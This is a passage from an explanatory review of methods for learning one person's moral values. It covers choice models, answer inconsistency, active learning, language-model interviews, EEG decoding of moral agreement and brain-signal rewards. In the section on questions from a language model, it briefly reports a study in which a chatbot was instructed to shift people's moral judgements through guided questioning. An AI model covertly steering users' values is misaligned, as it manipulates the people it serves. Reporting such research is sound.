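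The program predicted the rating of an untried action from the ratings of similar ones. It looked up how similar the actions were in a table and did not read their descriptions. If stealing a quarter had earned a low rating, the program would also avoid refusing to pay a taxi driver, as long as the table listed the two as similar. Wynn and colleagues took these tables from 20 language models and asked whether the program learned better when the table agreed more closely with human judgements of similarity.

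On the untried actions, programs whose tables agreed more with people tended to make more moral choices. Agreement had a correlation of 0.63 with the average morality rating of the actions chosen and −0.69 with the number of immoral actions, meaning those rated below 50. The results from the learning phase were weaker. The correlation with the average rating was 0.36, and programs with more human-like tables chose slightly more immoral actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions scored just below 50 and that severely bad choices became rarer.

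With a table made from the human similarity judgements, the program chose about 38 immoral actions in the 1,000 turns of the learning phase and 18 in the test phase. In a control experiment, the table counted two actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long, and the program chose 594 and 438 immoral actions in the same phases.

Of the work that uses explicit answers, this comes closest to the trial-and-error loop. It shows that a program can generalise from some moral ratings to others, but not that it can learn one person's values. Each reward came from the average of 20 people, all English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the program learned from their stored ratings rather than from live responses. Few people would put up with 1,000 turns, and a real person might rate the same action 40 one day and 55 another, whereas the noise had a standard deviation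 of one point on a scale of 100.

Results on one of the ten scales suggest that personal differences could be a problem. When the program had to learn how difficult people found the actions, a human-like table did not help it with actions it had not tried. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on the individual. The same may be true of the moral questions people disagree on, which are the ones where a personal value model would be most useful.

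### The same patients again

The choice model assumes that a person's weights stay the same from one answer to the next. Boerstler and colleagues tested how far this is true by asking people about the same patients repeatedly. Participants could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, judging 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients sometimes swapped between the left and right of the screen. The researchers ran two such studies and analysed only the people who had given at least half of the 600 answers, 19 in one study and 52 in the other.

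On easy cases, where almost everyone agreed, people chose the same patient about 99 percent of the time. On contested cases, they departed from their own usual choice about 10 to 18 percent of the time on average. In one contested pair from the larger study, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The group split almost evenly, and the average participant made their own more common choice 86 percent of the time. Even random answers would score at least 50 percent on this measure, so 86 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

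Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to alter it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice (for the pair just described, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). The best predictor of a change was how close the two patients scored under the participant's estimated weights, with closer scores making a change more likely.

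This inconsistency complicates active learning. The system learns little from a pair of patients whom the participant ranks far apart, because almost any plausible weights predict the same choice. Close calls show where one consideration begins to outweigh another, but those are the answers people change. In the footbridge example, each hypothesis predicted the participant's answer with 90 percent reliability. If people followed their principle only 86 percent of the time, which is about as consistent as Boerstler's participants were on contested cases, the question would yield 0.42 bits instead of 0.53. The answers would still be useful, but the system would need more of them.

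Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80 percent of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73 percent. The comparison behind this gap, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprisingly small, is not quite fair, because each single-session model learned from only 60 answers, whereas the models used to compare different people learned from all of a person's sessions. Even for a simulated participant who always followed fixed rules, models from different sessions agreed on only 89 percent of pairs, so a good part of the disagreement between sessions comes from fitting a model to so few answers.

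### Change or noise

A participant who answers differently in the second week may have wavered, or may have thought again and reached a better view. A system should average out wavering but follow a real change of mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to tell the two apart in a larger study. They analysed answers from 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions over up to two weeks. The scenarios described each patient by eight features. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated cases between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the case, and they again did so most often when the considerations conflicted.

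The researchers divided the participants by whether their answers were stable and whether the models fitted to successive sessions agreed. The two largest groups were the 147 people who were stable on both counts and the 153 who were unstable on both. A neural-network version of the choice model, trained separately on each participant, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict a person who gives different answers to the same question. But when the researchers trained the model on a single session and tested it on later ones, its error rate for the unstable group rose as they answered more questions in three of the four comparisons. Random inconsistency alone would have kept the error rate roughly level, so the weights were probably drifting.

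People whose answers were stable changed in a different way, coming to rely on fewer features over the sessions and giving more weight to the most important one. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case their earlier answers are more trustworthy. Or they may have been working out what they cared about in an unfamiliar problem, in which case their later answers are better. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, however many sessions there are, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

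Suppose the man with the care robot objected to every unrequested phone call in the first week and to hardly any in the third. The robot would start making these calls if its model gave extra weight to recent answers, but would make fewer of them if the model averaged all his answers. Someone would have to ask him whether he had come to see the calls as a kindness or had stopped reading the scenarios.

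### Values that do not fit the weights

Wrong assumptions about how people decide can also make the model inaccurate. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about whom they would give the kidney to and why. Some scored the patients on each feature and added up the points, much as the choice model does. Others based their decision on only a few of the features. Half of the participants treated a feature in a way that a single weight cannot express, such as by using a threshold. Six were unsure about some of their decisions, and four changed an opinion during the interview.

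A participant might think that waiting time matters only once a patient has waited more than five years. She would see no difference between one year and three, but the difference between four years and six would decide the case. A model that gives every year the same weight has to treat both gaps as equal, so it will overrate waiting time in the first comparison and underrate it in the second. More answers will only bring the model closer to the best compromise between these errors. Features can also interact. For example, a person might care about a patient's children mainly if the patient is young. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that the moral status of an act is not always a sum of separately weighted parts.

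Researchers can make the model more flexible. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, apply a rule learned from the participant's choices to each feature, then combine the results with a fixed formula such as Bradley and Terry's. On kidney decisions, their models predicted choices at least as well as earlier models, and people can read the learned rules. The project that the John Templeton Foundation describes is more ambitious. It would use Bayesian program learning, which searches for a short program that could have produced a person's decisions, to represent a "moral grammar" as a procedure rather than a list of weights. More flexible models need more answers, though, because the system has to choose among more forms that a person's values might take.

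Flexibility doesn't help if the relevant feature is missing, because Bayesian updating only redistributes probability among the hypotheses the system started with. Suppose the participant in the footbridge example would approve of pushing the man if it worked, but doesn't believe that a human body can stop a trolley. He says "no", and the system raises "never kills as a means" to 90 percent. If the same doubt leads him to say "no" to two more such stories, the figure reaches 99.9 percent, even though the hypothesis is false. A version of the story in which the push is sure to work would expose the mistake, but nothing would lead the system to choose it, because neither hypothesis includes his doubt. Even if the system included every relevant feature, different values might still lead to the same choices.

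### When random questions do as well

In their 2024 paper on active learning, Keswani and colleagues used simulations to test how much these problems matter when a system chooses its own questions. They created simulated participants with random weights, had each answer up to 50 comparisons, and checked how well the learned model predicted that participant's choices in 1,000 new comparisons. They compared two active-learning methods, one of them BALD, with a system that chose questions at random.

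When the participants' weights never changed and their answers contained no noise, active learning performed best, as expected. BALD kept its advantage when participants wavered only over close calls, even when they wavered a lot. But when the weights varied at random from one question to the next, active learning brought almost no benefit.

The researchers also had participants change their values partway through, for example by dropping every feature except the most important one or by switching to entirely new weights. With five features, BALD usually recovered and overtook random questioning within 10 to 20 comparisons. With ten features and a late or drastic change, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, through the end of the 50 comparisons. Their early questions were designed to estimate values that the participant no longer held, and the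 answers continued to influence which questions came next.

Wrong assumptions about the form of the values had a similar effect. Some simulated participants decided by if-then rules, while the system tried to fit weights to the features. With few features, active learning then did no better than random questions or slightly worse, and with many features BALD had only a marginal advantage. Choosing the questions also helped less when the system lacked more of the relevant features. The system may learn very little about the person from a question that is informative under the wrong model.

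Keswani and colleagues do not reject active learning, and note that other researchers have already used it to survey real people about fairness and the allocation of medical resources. Whether it helps depends on how people are inconsistent. Boerstler's participants wavered mostly over close calls, which BALD can tolerate. The drifting weights in *Moral Change or Noise?* are more worrying, at least for the people whose answers were least stable. A cautious designer would mix some random questions in with the chosen ones and repeat a few of them on different days. This would use up some of the participant's patience, but it could reveal that the model is wrong or that the person has changed.

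### Questions from a language model

All these systems choose from scenarios whose features a researcher fixed beforehand. A language model can generate questions about anything, so it might uncover a feature the researcher forgot. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this approach. It used a language model to question users in ordinary conversation and infer what they wanted in three areas, including moral reasoning. Users reported that this took less effort than writing instructions or labelling examples, and raised considerations they had not thought of. A single question, such as why the participant would not push the man, could have revealed the doubt about stopping the trolley that three well-chosen scenarios missed.

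*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) replaces the interview with a role-playing game. A language model with instructions drawn from anthropology infers a player's moral outlook on privacy from their story in the game. A few days later, the player answers ten yes-or-no questions, and the researchers compare the answers with the model's predictions. They also test versions without the anthropological material to see whether it adds anything. The design is sound because it tests the model on answers it has not seen. But ten questions are very few for judging how accurate its predictions are for any one person, since random guessing would get seven or more right about one time in six.

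A free conversation also makes it harder to explain why each question was asked. With BALD, anyone can check the calculation that selected a question. Language models tend to pursue some kinds of information over others, and *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulations to study how these tendencies differ between models and shape a series of questions. If the differences are large, two care robots could question the same man and form different accounts of him, because one kept asking about his safety and the other about his son.

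Questions can also change the opinions they are meant to measure. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to spend up to five minutes using questions and comparisons, without judging the person, to shift their rating of how immoral an event was. If the rating was low, the chatbot brought up things like irreversible harm, and if it was high, things like the pressure the wrongdoer was under. An interviewer who only wanted to understand a participant might ask many of the same questions.

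## What the brain's response to a moral violation reveals

All of these value models learn from answers that people give on purpose. A brain response could replace those answers only if it differs between things the participant finds right and things they find wrong, and a computer can recognise the difference after a single scenario. Researchers have found such differences by averaging many recordings. Attempts to recognise them in single responses have mostly failed, and the main apparent success may have little to do with morality.

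### Words that clash with a reader's values

Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009), in *Right or Wrong?*, recorded EEG from two groups of Dutch men who were likely to disagree: 21 members of a strict Christian political party and 22 non-religious men who voted for parties with opposing programmes. The men read statements word by word on a screen and rated how far they agreed with each one. A typical statement was "I think euthanasia is an acceptable course of action", and some men saw "unacceptable" instead of "acceptable". The researchers timed the brain response from this word because it was the first to show which side the statement took.

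A word that clashed with one group's values agreed with the other group's, so differences in length or familiarity between the two words could not explain a result that held for both groups. The researchers also tested the same words in sentences that named the issue only afterwards, such as "I think it is acceptable that people consider euthanasia". When the word appeared, there was nothing yet to object to, and the brain responses did not differ.

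In the main statements, the brain's response did differ between words that clashed with the reader's values and words that fitted them. Both groups showed the same pattern, but on opposite statements. Compared with fitting words, clashing words raised the average voltage by 0.50 microvolts (millionths of a volt) between 200 and 250 milliseconds after the word appeared, lowered it by 0.50 around 400 milliseconds, and raised it by 0.46 between 500 and 650 milliseconds.

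The dip at 400 milliseconds is a wave called the N400, which grows when a word is hard to fit into its context, as in "He took his coffee with cream and dog". Van Berkum and colleagues suggest several reasons it might appear here. The readers may have expected a different word, or the emotional force of the statement may have made them analyse the word more closely. "Good" or "bad" may also be part of what a word like "euthanasia" means to a particular person, which would make the clash partly one of meaning.

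The later rise is the late positive potential, or LPP. Emotional pictures and words produce it too, especially unpleasant ones, and researchers usually take it as a sign of extra attention to something important to the person. Van Berkum and colleagues had not predicted the early rise at 200 milliseconds. They suspect it is the start of the same long LPP, which the N400 briefly cancels out.

These figures come only from statements with which a man strongly agreed or strongly disagreed, in line with his group. When the researchers added the milder answers, all three differences shrank to about a third of a microvolt. They reasonably take this as support for their interpretation, since mild disagreement should have a milder effect. But this drop is a problem for a system meant to learn one person's values, because strong opinions that match a person's party are the easiest to guess without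 brain recordings. Van Berkum and colleagues also could not tell whether the response reflected deep moral values or a more superficial dislike of the issue, or of the sort of people who hold the opposite view.

*Online processing of moral transgressions* (Leuthold, Filik and colleagues, 2015) compared moral violations with sentences that contradicted general knowledge. Both increased the P200, a positive wave at about 200 milliseconds. From about 320 milliseconds, words that contradicted general knowledge produced a larger N400, while morally unacceptable words produced a larger positive wave. Leuthold and colleagues interpret this later positive wave as a quick sorting into good and bad. The P200 therefore cannot be used to tell a moral violation from a false statement. The N400 is also unreliable for this, because it grew only for false statements in this experiment but grew for moral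 disagreement in Van Berkum's.

*Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* (2026) describes a common interpretation of these results, in which early waves such as the P200 reflect a first emotional reaction and the direction of attention, and later positive waves reflect a slower evaluation. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic detection of moral information*, found evidence that part of the early processing is automatic. They measured the visual mismatch response, a wave that occurs when the brain automatically detects a change in what a person sees. Only immoral stimuli produced an early version of this wave, and it was equally large whether or not the stimuli mattered for the participant's task. This is encouraging for efforts to measure moral reactions without asking for them, but the result still describes averages.

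### When a machine decides differently

A care robot would need to know how its user reacts to what it does. Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025) studied a similar situation in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine dilemma*. Their 34 participants looked at pictures from the Moral Machine and chose which group the self-driving car should spare. They then saw a decision that was presented as an artificial intelligence's but came from a simple program. Each of the 100 pictures appeared twice, and the program's decision matched the participant's choice once and differed from it once.

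Two positive brain waves were larger when the program disagreed with the participant: the P300 (which the researchers call the P3), between 322 and 422 milliseconds after the decision appeared, and the LPP, between 500 and 900 milliseconds. Participants also rated these decisions as much less acceptable. The researchers knew what each participant thought because the participant had just told them, whereas in many experiments of this kind researchers have to assume it.

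The P300 has a variant that appears towards the front of the head after surprising events. Bertheau and colleagues found the difference at the front and centre of the head but not further back, and they conclude that the disagreements may have surprised their participants. This is a problem for a system meant to detect moral objection, because disagreement and surprise always occurred together in this experiment. When the machine disagreed, skulls also appeared over the characters the participant had tried to save. The machine never disagreed about something morally trivial, such as which of two equally good roads to take, so nobody knows how much of the effect would have remained in that case.

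Bertheau and colleagues suggest that these waves could one day help a car detect that its passengers find a decision unacceptable. They did not try to identify the waves in single responses, and they say this needs further research.

### Kinds of moral violation

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. It is much slower than EEG but shows far more precisely where the activity occurs. In a 2023 study, Frederic Hopp, René Weber and colleagues scanned people while they rated short descriptions of bad behaviour. Some described moral violations, such as cheating on a test, and others described behaviour that only broke a convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon.

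The researchers sorted the moral violations according to Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, the 64 participants used the same network of brain regions to judge all kinds of moral violation, and this network overlapped with the regions people use to think about other people's minds. The finer pattern of activity differed between categories, and a machine-learning algorithm could use it to identify which kind of violation a person was judging.

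The algorithm successfully decoded something moral, but this would hardly help a system that invents its own scenarios. Such a system already has the category of each story, such as loyalty or fairness, and has to infer whether the participant objects to what happened in it. Descriptions in the same category may also share a subject, so the algorithm may have partly recognised what people were reading about, not only how they judged it. The university's account also mentions differences between the responses of liberals and conservatives, but those again describe groups.

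### Why an average difference can vanish in a single response

The effects in Van Berkum's experiment were about half a microvolt, and the unrelated activity in any one recording is many times larger. Each man contributed roughly 30 usable responses to clashing words and 30 to fitting ones. If the voltage after a single word had a standard deviation of 5 microvolts, a made-up but plausible figure, the difference between one man's two averages would have a standard error of about 1.3 microvolts, more than twice the effect. Averaging across all 43 men would reduce the standard error to about 0.2 microvolts, small enough to detect a half-microvolt effect clearly.

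A computer that has to classify one response gets no help from the other responses. With a single measurement, the best it can do is set a cut-off halfway between the two averages and see on which side the new voltage falls. If the voltages follow a bell curve, the probability that it is right is

P(correct) = Φ(d / 2)

where d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Here d is 0.5/5, or 0.1, and the computer is right 52 percent of the time. To be right 76 percent of the time, it would need a difference of about 7 microvolts.

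Combining 25 independent measurements that each have a d of 0.1 would raise accuracy to 60 percent, and combining 100 would raise it to 69 percent. But neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same activity, so 64 electrodes provide far fewer than 64 independent measurements. Measurements taken close together in time overlap in the same way. The computer also has to use a limited number of examples to work out which measurements to trust.

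Decoding accuracy matters a great deal to the learning loop, because a response classified with 52 percent accuracy provides at most about a thousandth of a bit of information about whether the participant agrees. By comparison, one button press in the footbridge example provided about half a bit about the participant's principles.

### How the decoder works

In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, Gherman and Zander (2025) used a common type of decoder. Their participants read statements one word at a time, and the last word determined each statement's moral stance, as in "Women in Iran deserve more independence". The decoder had to classify the one second of EEG that followed a word.

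The decoder first filters the recording to keep only activity between 0.1 and 15 cycles per second. This removes most of the slow drift caused by sweat and shifting electrodes, and much of the fast muscle activity, while preserving slow waves such as the N400 and the LPP. The decoder then discards the first 200 milliseconds after the word appears, when the response mainly reflects seeing the word. It divides the next 600 milliseconds into 12 windows of 50 milliseconds and averages each electrode's signal within each window. With 64 electrodes, this turns each response into a list of 768 numbers.

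Linear discriminant analysis then places the flat boundary between the two classes. It multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total (after a constant adjustment) determines the class. The weights come from the formula

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average responses in the two classes, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies and how much each pair of numbers varies together. A number gets a large weight if the two classes differ on it by a lot compared with its usual variation. The decoder can also use the covariance matrix to cancel noise. If one electrode picks up the moral response plus some unrelated activity, and a second picks up only the unrelated activity, the decoder can subtract that activity by giving the second electrode a negative weight.

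The table has nearly 300,000 separate entries for 768 numbers, far too many to estimate from one participant reading 160 statements. A decoder that relied on the raw estimates would treat chance variation in the data as patterns. Both Gherman and Zander and Andreeßen used a regularised version of the method, which pulls the estimates towards a simpler table.

A decoder can do very well on the examples it learned from, so researchers have to test it on others. Gherman and Zander trained a separate decoder for each participant on 80 percent of that person's responses. They divided this portion into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. The average result is the calibration accuracy, which their table calls training accuracy. They then tested each decoder on the remaining 20 percent. However, they chose the time windows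 partly from responses averaged over all participants, which may have given the decoders a small advantage even on this final test.

A decoder that guesses will be right about half the time, but with few test examples it may easily score 60 percent by luck. Gherman and Zander therefore required each participant's decoder to exceed the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for a guesser's score. After exclusions, a typical participant had about 114 moral responses for training, which puts the threshold at roughly 58 percent. The threshold is about 65 percent for the 29 or so responses in the final test, so a score of 62 percent there would not show that the decoder did better than guessing for that participant.

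### Pictures and old recordings

In Andreeßen's unsuccessful attempt to decode moral evaluation, four participants looked at 300 photographs from a public collection. Other people had already rated how morally acceptable and how pleasant each photograph was. A hundred showed something morally bad, a hundred were unpleasant but morally neutral, and a hundred were neutral in both respects. Including the unpleasant but morally neutral photographs was sensible because moral violations usually upset people too, and a decoder that detected only the upset could be mistaken for one that detected moral evaluation.

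The decoder was wrong 50.3 percent of the time when distinguishing morally bad pictures from neutral ones, and 50 percent of the time when distinguishing them from unpleasant ones. The averaged responses also did not differ significantly at the three electrodes that Andreeßen compared. The experiment reveals little about decoding because it had only four participants and the pictures may not have produced a measurable moral response.

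She then obtained the recordings from Van Berkum's and Leuthold's experiments, in which the averages did differ, and applied the same method to each participant. The decoder was wrong on 47 percent of the strict Christians' responses, 52.1 percent of the non-Christians' and 50.3 percent of those from 24 of Leuthold's participants. It was right on up to 64 percent of responses for a few people but as few as 34 percent for others, which is roughly the spread that guessing would produce with so few responses per person. This decoder could therefore use almost nothing in the recordings, even though they contain a dependable average difference.

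Andreeßen suspects that the labels were partly to blame. The picture ratings came from strangers, the labels for Van Berkum's statements were based on the presumed beliefs of each religious group, and those for Leuthold's stories were based on general social norms. If a participant disagreed, the decoder learned from a mislabelled example. Wrong labels do harm, but probably not enough to explain these results. About 13 percent of the answers in Van Berkum's experiment went against the participant's group. If 13 percent of the labels were wrong, a decoder that correctly recognised agreement 70 percent of the time would still match about 65 percent of them, although the errors would also make its training somewhat worse.

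She proposed a new experiment that would use each participant's own ratings as the labels, and hoped it would produce workable decoders. She also recommended trying newer classification methods, including deep learning.

### Moral words and moral agreement

Gherman and Zander (2024) took up the problem of labels in *Decoding Moral Judgement from Text*, a pilot with three participants. They showed participants news clips about immigration, racism, sexism and homosexuality. After each clip, participants read ten statements that they believed were comments by strangers and pressed a button to indicate whether they agreed. The researchers left out any statement to which a participant's answer differed from the one they had expected.

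The researchers tried to decode whether a statement agreed with the participant's own moral view (moral congruence) and whether something struck the participant as morally charged, as either right or wrong (moral salience). To test for congruence, they compared statements that participants accepted with statements they rejected. To test for salience, they compared the decisive last words of the statements with neutral words such as "concept" and "eventually". The decoder distinguished moral from neutral words with an accuracy of 77 or 78 percent, depending on the time windows. For moral congruence it reached only 50 or 57 percent, and only one participant exceeded the threshold, with 65 percent in the later windows.

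For the 2025 study, Gherman and Zander used questionnaires to select people with strongly egalitarian views, so that the statements would reliably please or offend them. They analysed 13 participants. Each read 160 statements, half of which were expected to be agreeable, and the researchers again removed the roughly 10 percent that had not produced the expected answer. The participants also read 160 factual statements that were either true ("The taste of sugar is sweet") or false ("A baby cat is called a puppy"). The average accuracies were as follows.

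| What the decoder had to distinguish | Calibration | Final test | Final test, brain activity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words from neutral words | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| False from true statements | 66% | 62% | 59% |
| Statements the participant rejected from those they accepted | 49% | 52% | 52% |

For the last column, the researchers used software to separate the recording into components and removed those that did not appear to come from the brain, such as eye movements. The results hardly changed, so the decoder was not simply detecting blinks.

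The researchers could not decode moral congruence with this method, even though the participants had strong views and their own answers had confirmed the labels. One of the 13 participants exceeded the threshold during calibration, or two when the researchers used only brain activity. Guessing passes that threshold 5 percent of the time, so at least one of 13 participants would pass by chance about half the time. The averaged responses to accepted and rejected statements were also nearly indistinguishable, and they did not show the late positive wave that Van Berkum had found for objectionable words.

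With the same participants, electrodes and presentation of words, the same decoder could tell false factual statements from true ones better than chance. Poor equipment or inattentive readers therefore cannot explain the decoder's failure to detect moral agreement. However, the factual accuracy of 62 percent is modest. It is clearly above chance for the group, but for one person it falls just short of the threshold that a final test of about 30 statements would require.

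### The word after the cross

The 76 percent for moral salience is the most impressive figure in this line of research, but the moral and neutral words differed in more than their moral content. Every moral word came at the end of its statement, after a cross had appeared on the screen for about half a second. The neutral words came in the middle, with no cross before them. Moral words also stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds, compared with a little over 0.8 seconds for most neutral words.

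The difference in duration is probably harmless, because the decoder used nothing later than 800 milliseconds after the word appeared, when the neutral words were still on the screen. The cross is a more serious problem. Its appearance produces its own brain response, which could overlap with the response to the word. It also warned participants that the next word would complete the statement, and when that word arrived they could settle what the statement meant and choose a button. They had no such reason to prepare for "should" or "about". A decoder could therefore do well by detecting the word that participants had been waiting for, whatever the statement was about.

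Van Berkum and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in their data. They used "acceptable" and "unacceptable" both before and after the statement named the issue. From about 350 to 400 milliseconds, the response was more positive when the word came after the issue, whether or not the word clashed with the reader's values. They thought this might be a general response to words that matter for one's values, but the words occupied different positions in the sentence, so they drew no conclusion. Gherman and Zander found a broad positive wave between 400 and 800 milliseconds for moral words compared with neutral ones, which they attribute to the LPP. This wave occurs at a similar time and in the same direction as the difference that Van Berkum and colleagues left uninterpreted.

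Gherman and Zander acknowledge most of this. They list the position and the cross among their study's limitations, and add that moral words are more emotional than neutral ones and contribute more to the meaning of a sentence. They do not attribute the effect to morality alone, and they describe the comparison between accepted and rejected statements as a more direct test of moral processes. This is a fair reading of the data, so their abstract's claim that "moral salience was successfully decoded" is too strong.

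Morality may still account for some of the 76 percent accuracy. Gherman and Zander cite a 2020 experiment that averaged responses and found a larger LPP for moral than for non-moral words, even after controlling for emotion. But in the other two comparisons, where the words had the same position, accuracy fell to 62 and 52 percent.

Gherman and Zander's recordings would allow a better test, in which a decoder tries to distinguish the last words of the moral statements from those of the factual statements. In both sets, the last word followed a cross, stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds and led to a choice between three buttons. The researchers do not report this comparison. It would also have weaknesses, because only the moral statements followed upsetting news clips, and the participants read the two sets in separate parts of the session. A new experiment could avoid both problems by asking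 participants to agree or disagree with a mix of moral statements and statements about matters of taste, such as whether soup should be salty.

Even a clean measure of moral salience would have limited use in the learning loop, because the system deliberately writes scenarios that raise moral questions. The measure could help where people differ about what counts as a moral matter. One man may see the robot's phone call as a question of his rights, while his neighbour sees only a practical arrangement. Gherman and Zander did not test whether a decoder can detect this difference, because they classified the words as moral or neutral in advance.

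### What a better decoder would have to achieve

In a 2021 experiment described in Gherman and Zander's pilot, Hundrieser, Mattes and Stahl decoded moral agreement from brain activity. Participants read statements such as "Wars are acceptable" and answered yes or no. The researchers could predict whether they agreed from the pattern of activity across the scalp, starting 180 milliseconds after the decisive word. This may conflict with the chance-level results because the experiments used different methods of analysis or different statements. Gherman and Zander used the same fairly simple kind of decoder as Andreeßen, and a more powerful one might extract more from the same recordings.

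A system that uses brain responses instead of button presses would also need a decoder shown to work when people are not preparing to answer. Van Berkum's participants rated every statement, and Gherman and Zander's chose an answer to each one within three seconds. People may evaluate a statement differently when they know they have to respond to it. Gherman and Zander recommend further experiments without explicit answers, and they note that they analysed their recordings afterwards rather than decoding responses as they occurred.

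Beating chance across a group of participants is also much easier than reading one person's opinion. Suppose a decoder correctly tells agreement from disagreement 55 percent of the time, which a large enough experiment could distinguish from guessing. Starting from even odds that the man objects to unrequested phone calls, the system would need about 90 responses on average to reach 90 percent confidence about his view. All 90 scenarios would have to raise exactly the same question, so decoding single responses would have little advantage over averaging them.

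## Using brain responses as the reward for trial-and-error learning

To turn a brain response into a reward, the system shows a person an action, records about a second of EEG and runs a decoder on the recording. In the simplest scheme, the reward is −1 if the decoder detects an objection and +1 if it does not. The learner keeps an average score for each action and increasingly picks the actions with the highest averages, but it still tries others occasionally in case the early readings were wrong.

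The working examples involve cursors, games and driving, because decoders have mostly failed to detect moral agreement in single brain responses. Most of these examples use the error-related potential, a brain response that appears when someone notices a mistake, including one made by a machine.

### Learning from unreliable readings

Suppose a decoder is right 66 percent of the time, both for actions the person accepts and for actions the person rejects. An acceptable action then receives a reward of +1 on 66 percent of tries and −1 on the rest, for an average of 0.32. An objectionable action averages −0.32. For a decoder with accuracy p, the two averages are 2p − 1 and 1 − 2p. Errors at this rate narrow the gap between the average rewards but do not reverse it, so a learner that tries each action often enough will come to prefer the acceptable ones. At 50 percent accuracy, both averages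 are zero, and the rewards give the learner no information about which actions the person accepts.

With only a few tries per action, an objectionable action can score well by luck. The same decoder has about a 4 percent chance (0.34³) of missing an objection three times in a row. If the learner tried 50 objectionable actions three times each, the decoder would detect no objection to about two of them. The learner would favour those two until later readings lowered their scores.

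Scoring every response as +1 or −1 also discards information, because a decoder can usually give a probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticizes earlier systems for often treating the error response as a yes or no. If q is the decoder's probability that the person noticed an error, the reward could be 1 − 2q. A doubtful reading of 55 percent would then give a reward of −0.1, and a clear one of 95 percent would give −0.9.

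### The cursor that found its target

The best-known demonstration is *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016). Participants watched a cursor jump between neighbouring points on a grid, with one point marked as the target. Their only task was to watch, according to a TU Berlin press release on the science news service idw.

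In Neuroadaptive's *Human-Computer Interaction*, Zander and Krol explain that the cursor at first jumped at random. The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish the brain's response to jumps towards the target from its response to jumps away from it. The computer then used the decoder to work out which directions drew "good" responses, and steered the cursor that way. The participants did not know that they were communicating anything. Zander Labs' *Harnessing the power of the human brain* adds that the cursor reached the target in significantly fewer steps than without the brain signal.

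This cursor task is much easier than learning someone's moral values. The researchers knew where the target was, so they had correct labels for training the decoder. The cursor could also move in only a few directions, and a person can watch many jumps in one sitting.

It is also unclear what the signal measured. Zander Labs describes it as the brain's "judgment or reward function", but also as surprise, which grows the further an event departs from what the person expected. Both descriptions fit the grid task, because viewers expected and wanted the cursor to approach the target. But in a moral story, readers can condemn an act they expected, such as a swindler cheating a widow.

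The signal might also have reflected salience (how much an event stands out) more than valence (whether the person finds it good or bad). A jump towards the marked point may look more striking than a jump away from it. Krol and others from the same group took up this objection in 2019 in *Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control*, which reports "first indications of separate cortical processes" for the two. DFG's report on the project goes further, stating that the researchers identified the separate brain areas involved. If salience and valence have separate signals, a decoder could in principle pick out valence, but that would not show that the 2016 decoder had done so. One test would be to ask participants to hope that the cursor avoids the marked point. Every jump would look the same as before, but the jumps that had been good would now be bad, and vice versa.

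Researchers similarly disagree about the reward positivity, a brain wave that is larger when people win money than when they lose it. Mulligan and Hajcak explain that some newer data suggest the wave grows after any salient outcome, good or bad. Earlier tests of salience had compared expected outcomes with unexpected ones, so Mulligan and Hajcak used a gambling task with equally likely outcomes. If researchers dispute what a brain wave means even when people win or lose money, its meaning will be even harder to establish for a moral story.

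### Games and cars

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, used error responses to help a program learn simple games. They built three grid games with OpenAI's Gym software, including a much simplified version of an Atari game about catching eggs. The hardest was a maze, where the game itself gave a reward only at the end, for winning or losing. Five people watched the program make a move every 1.5 seconds.

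In the basic version, the program lost points whenever the decoder detected an error response. Somebody had to watch every move until the program had mastered the maze, which took about 2,070 moves on average, or 52 minutes. The researchers then tried collecting all the feedback in advance, from a small set of attempts at the maze. They used it to estimate how good the observer thought each possible move was, and turned the estimates into a reward. Their model assumed that an observer is more likely, but not certain, to approve of a better move, so a single wrong reading could not determine an estimate. The kidney studies estimated weights from inconsistent choices in a similar way. With 20 attempts, the method needed about 506 labelled moves, or 13 minutes of watching, and the program learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as without brain feedback.

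The decoder was far from perfect. In an analysis of 12 people, it recognised 73 percent of the program's errors and 70 percent of its correct moves. The program could still learn because it also had the game's own reward. Its total reward after n games was

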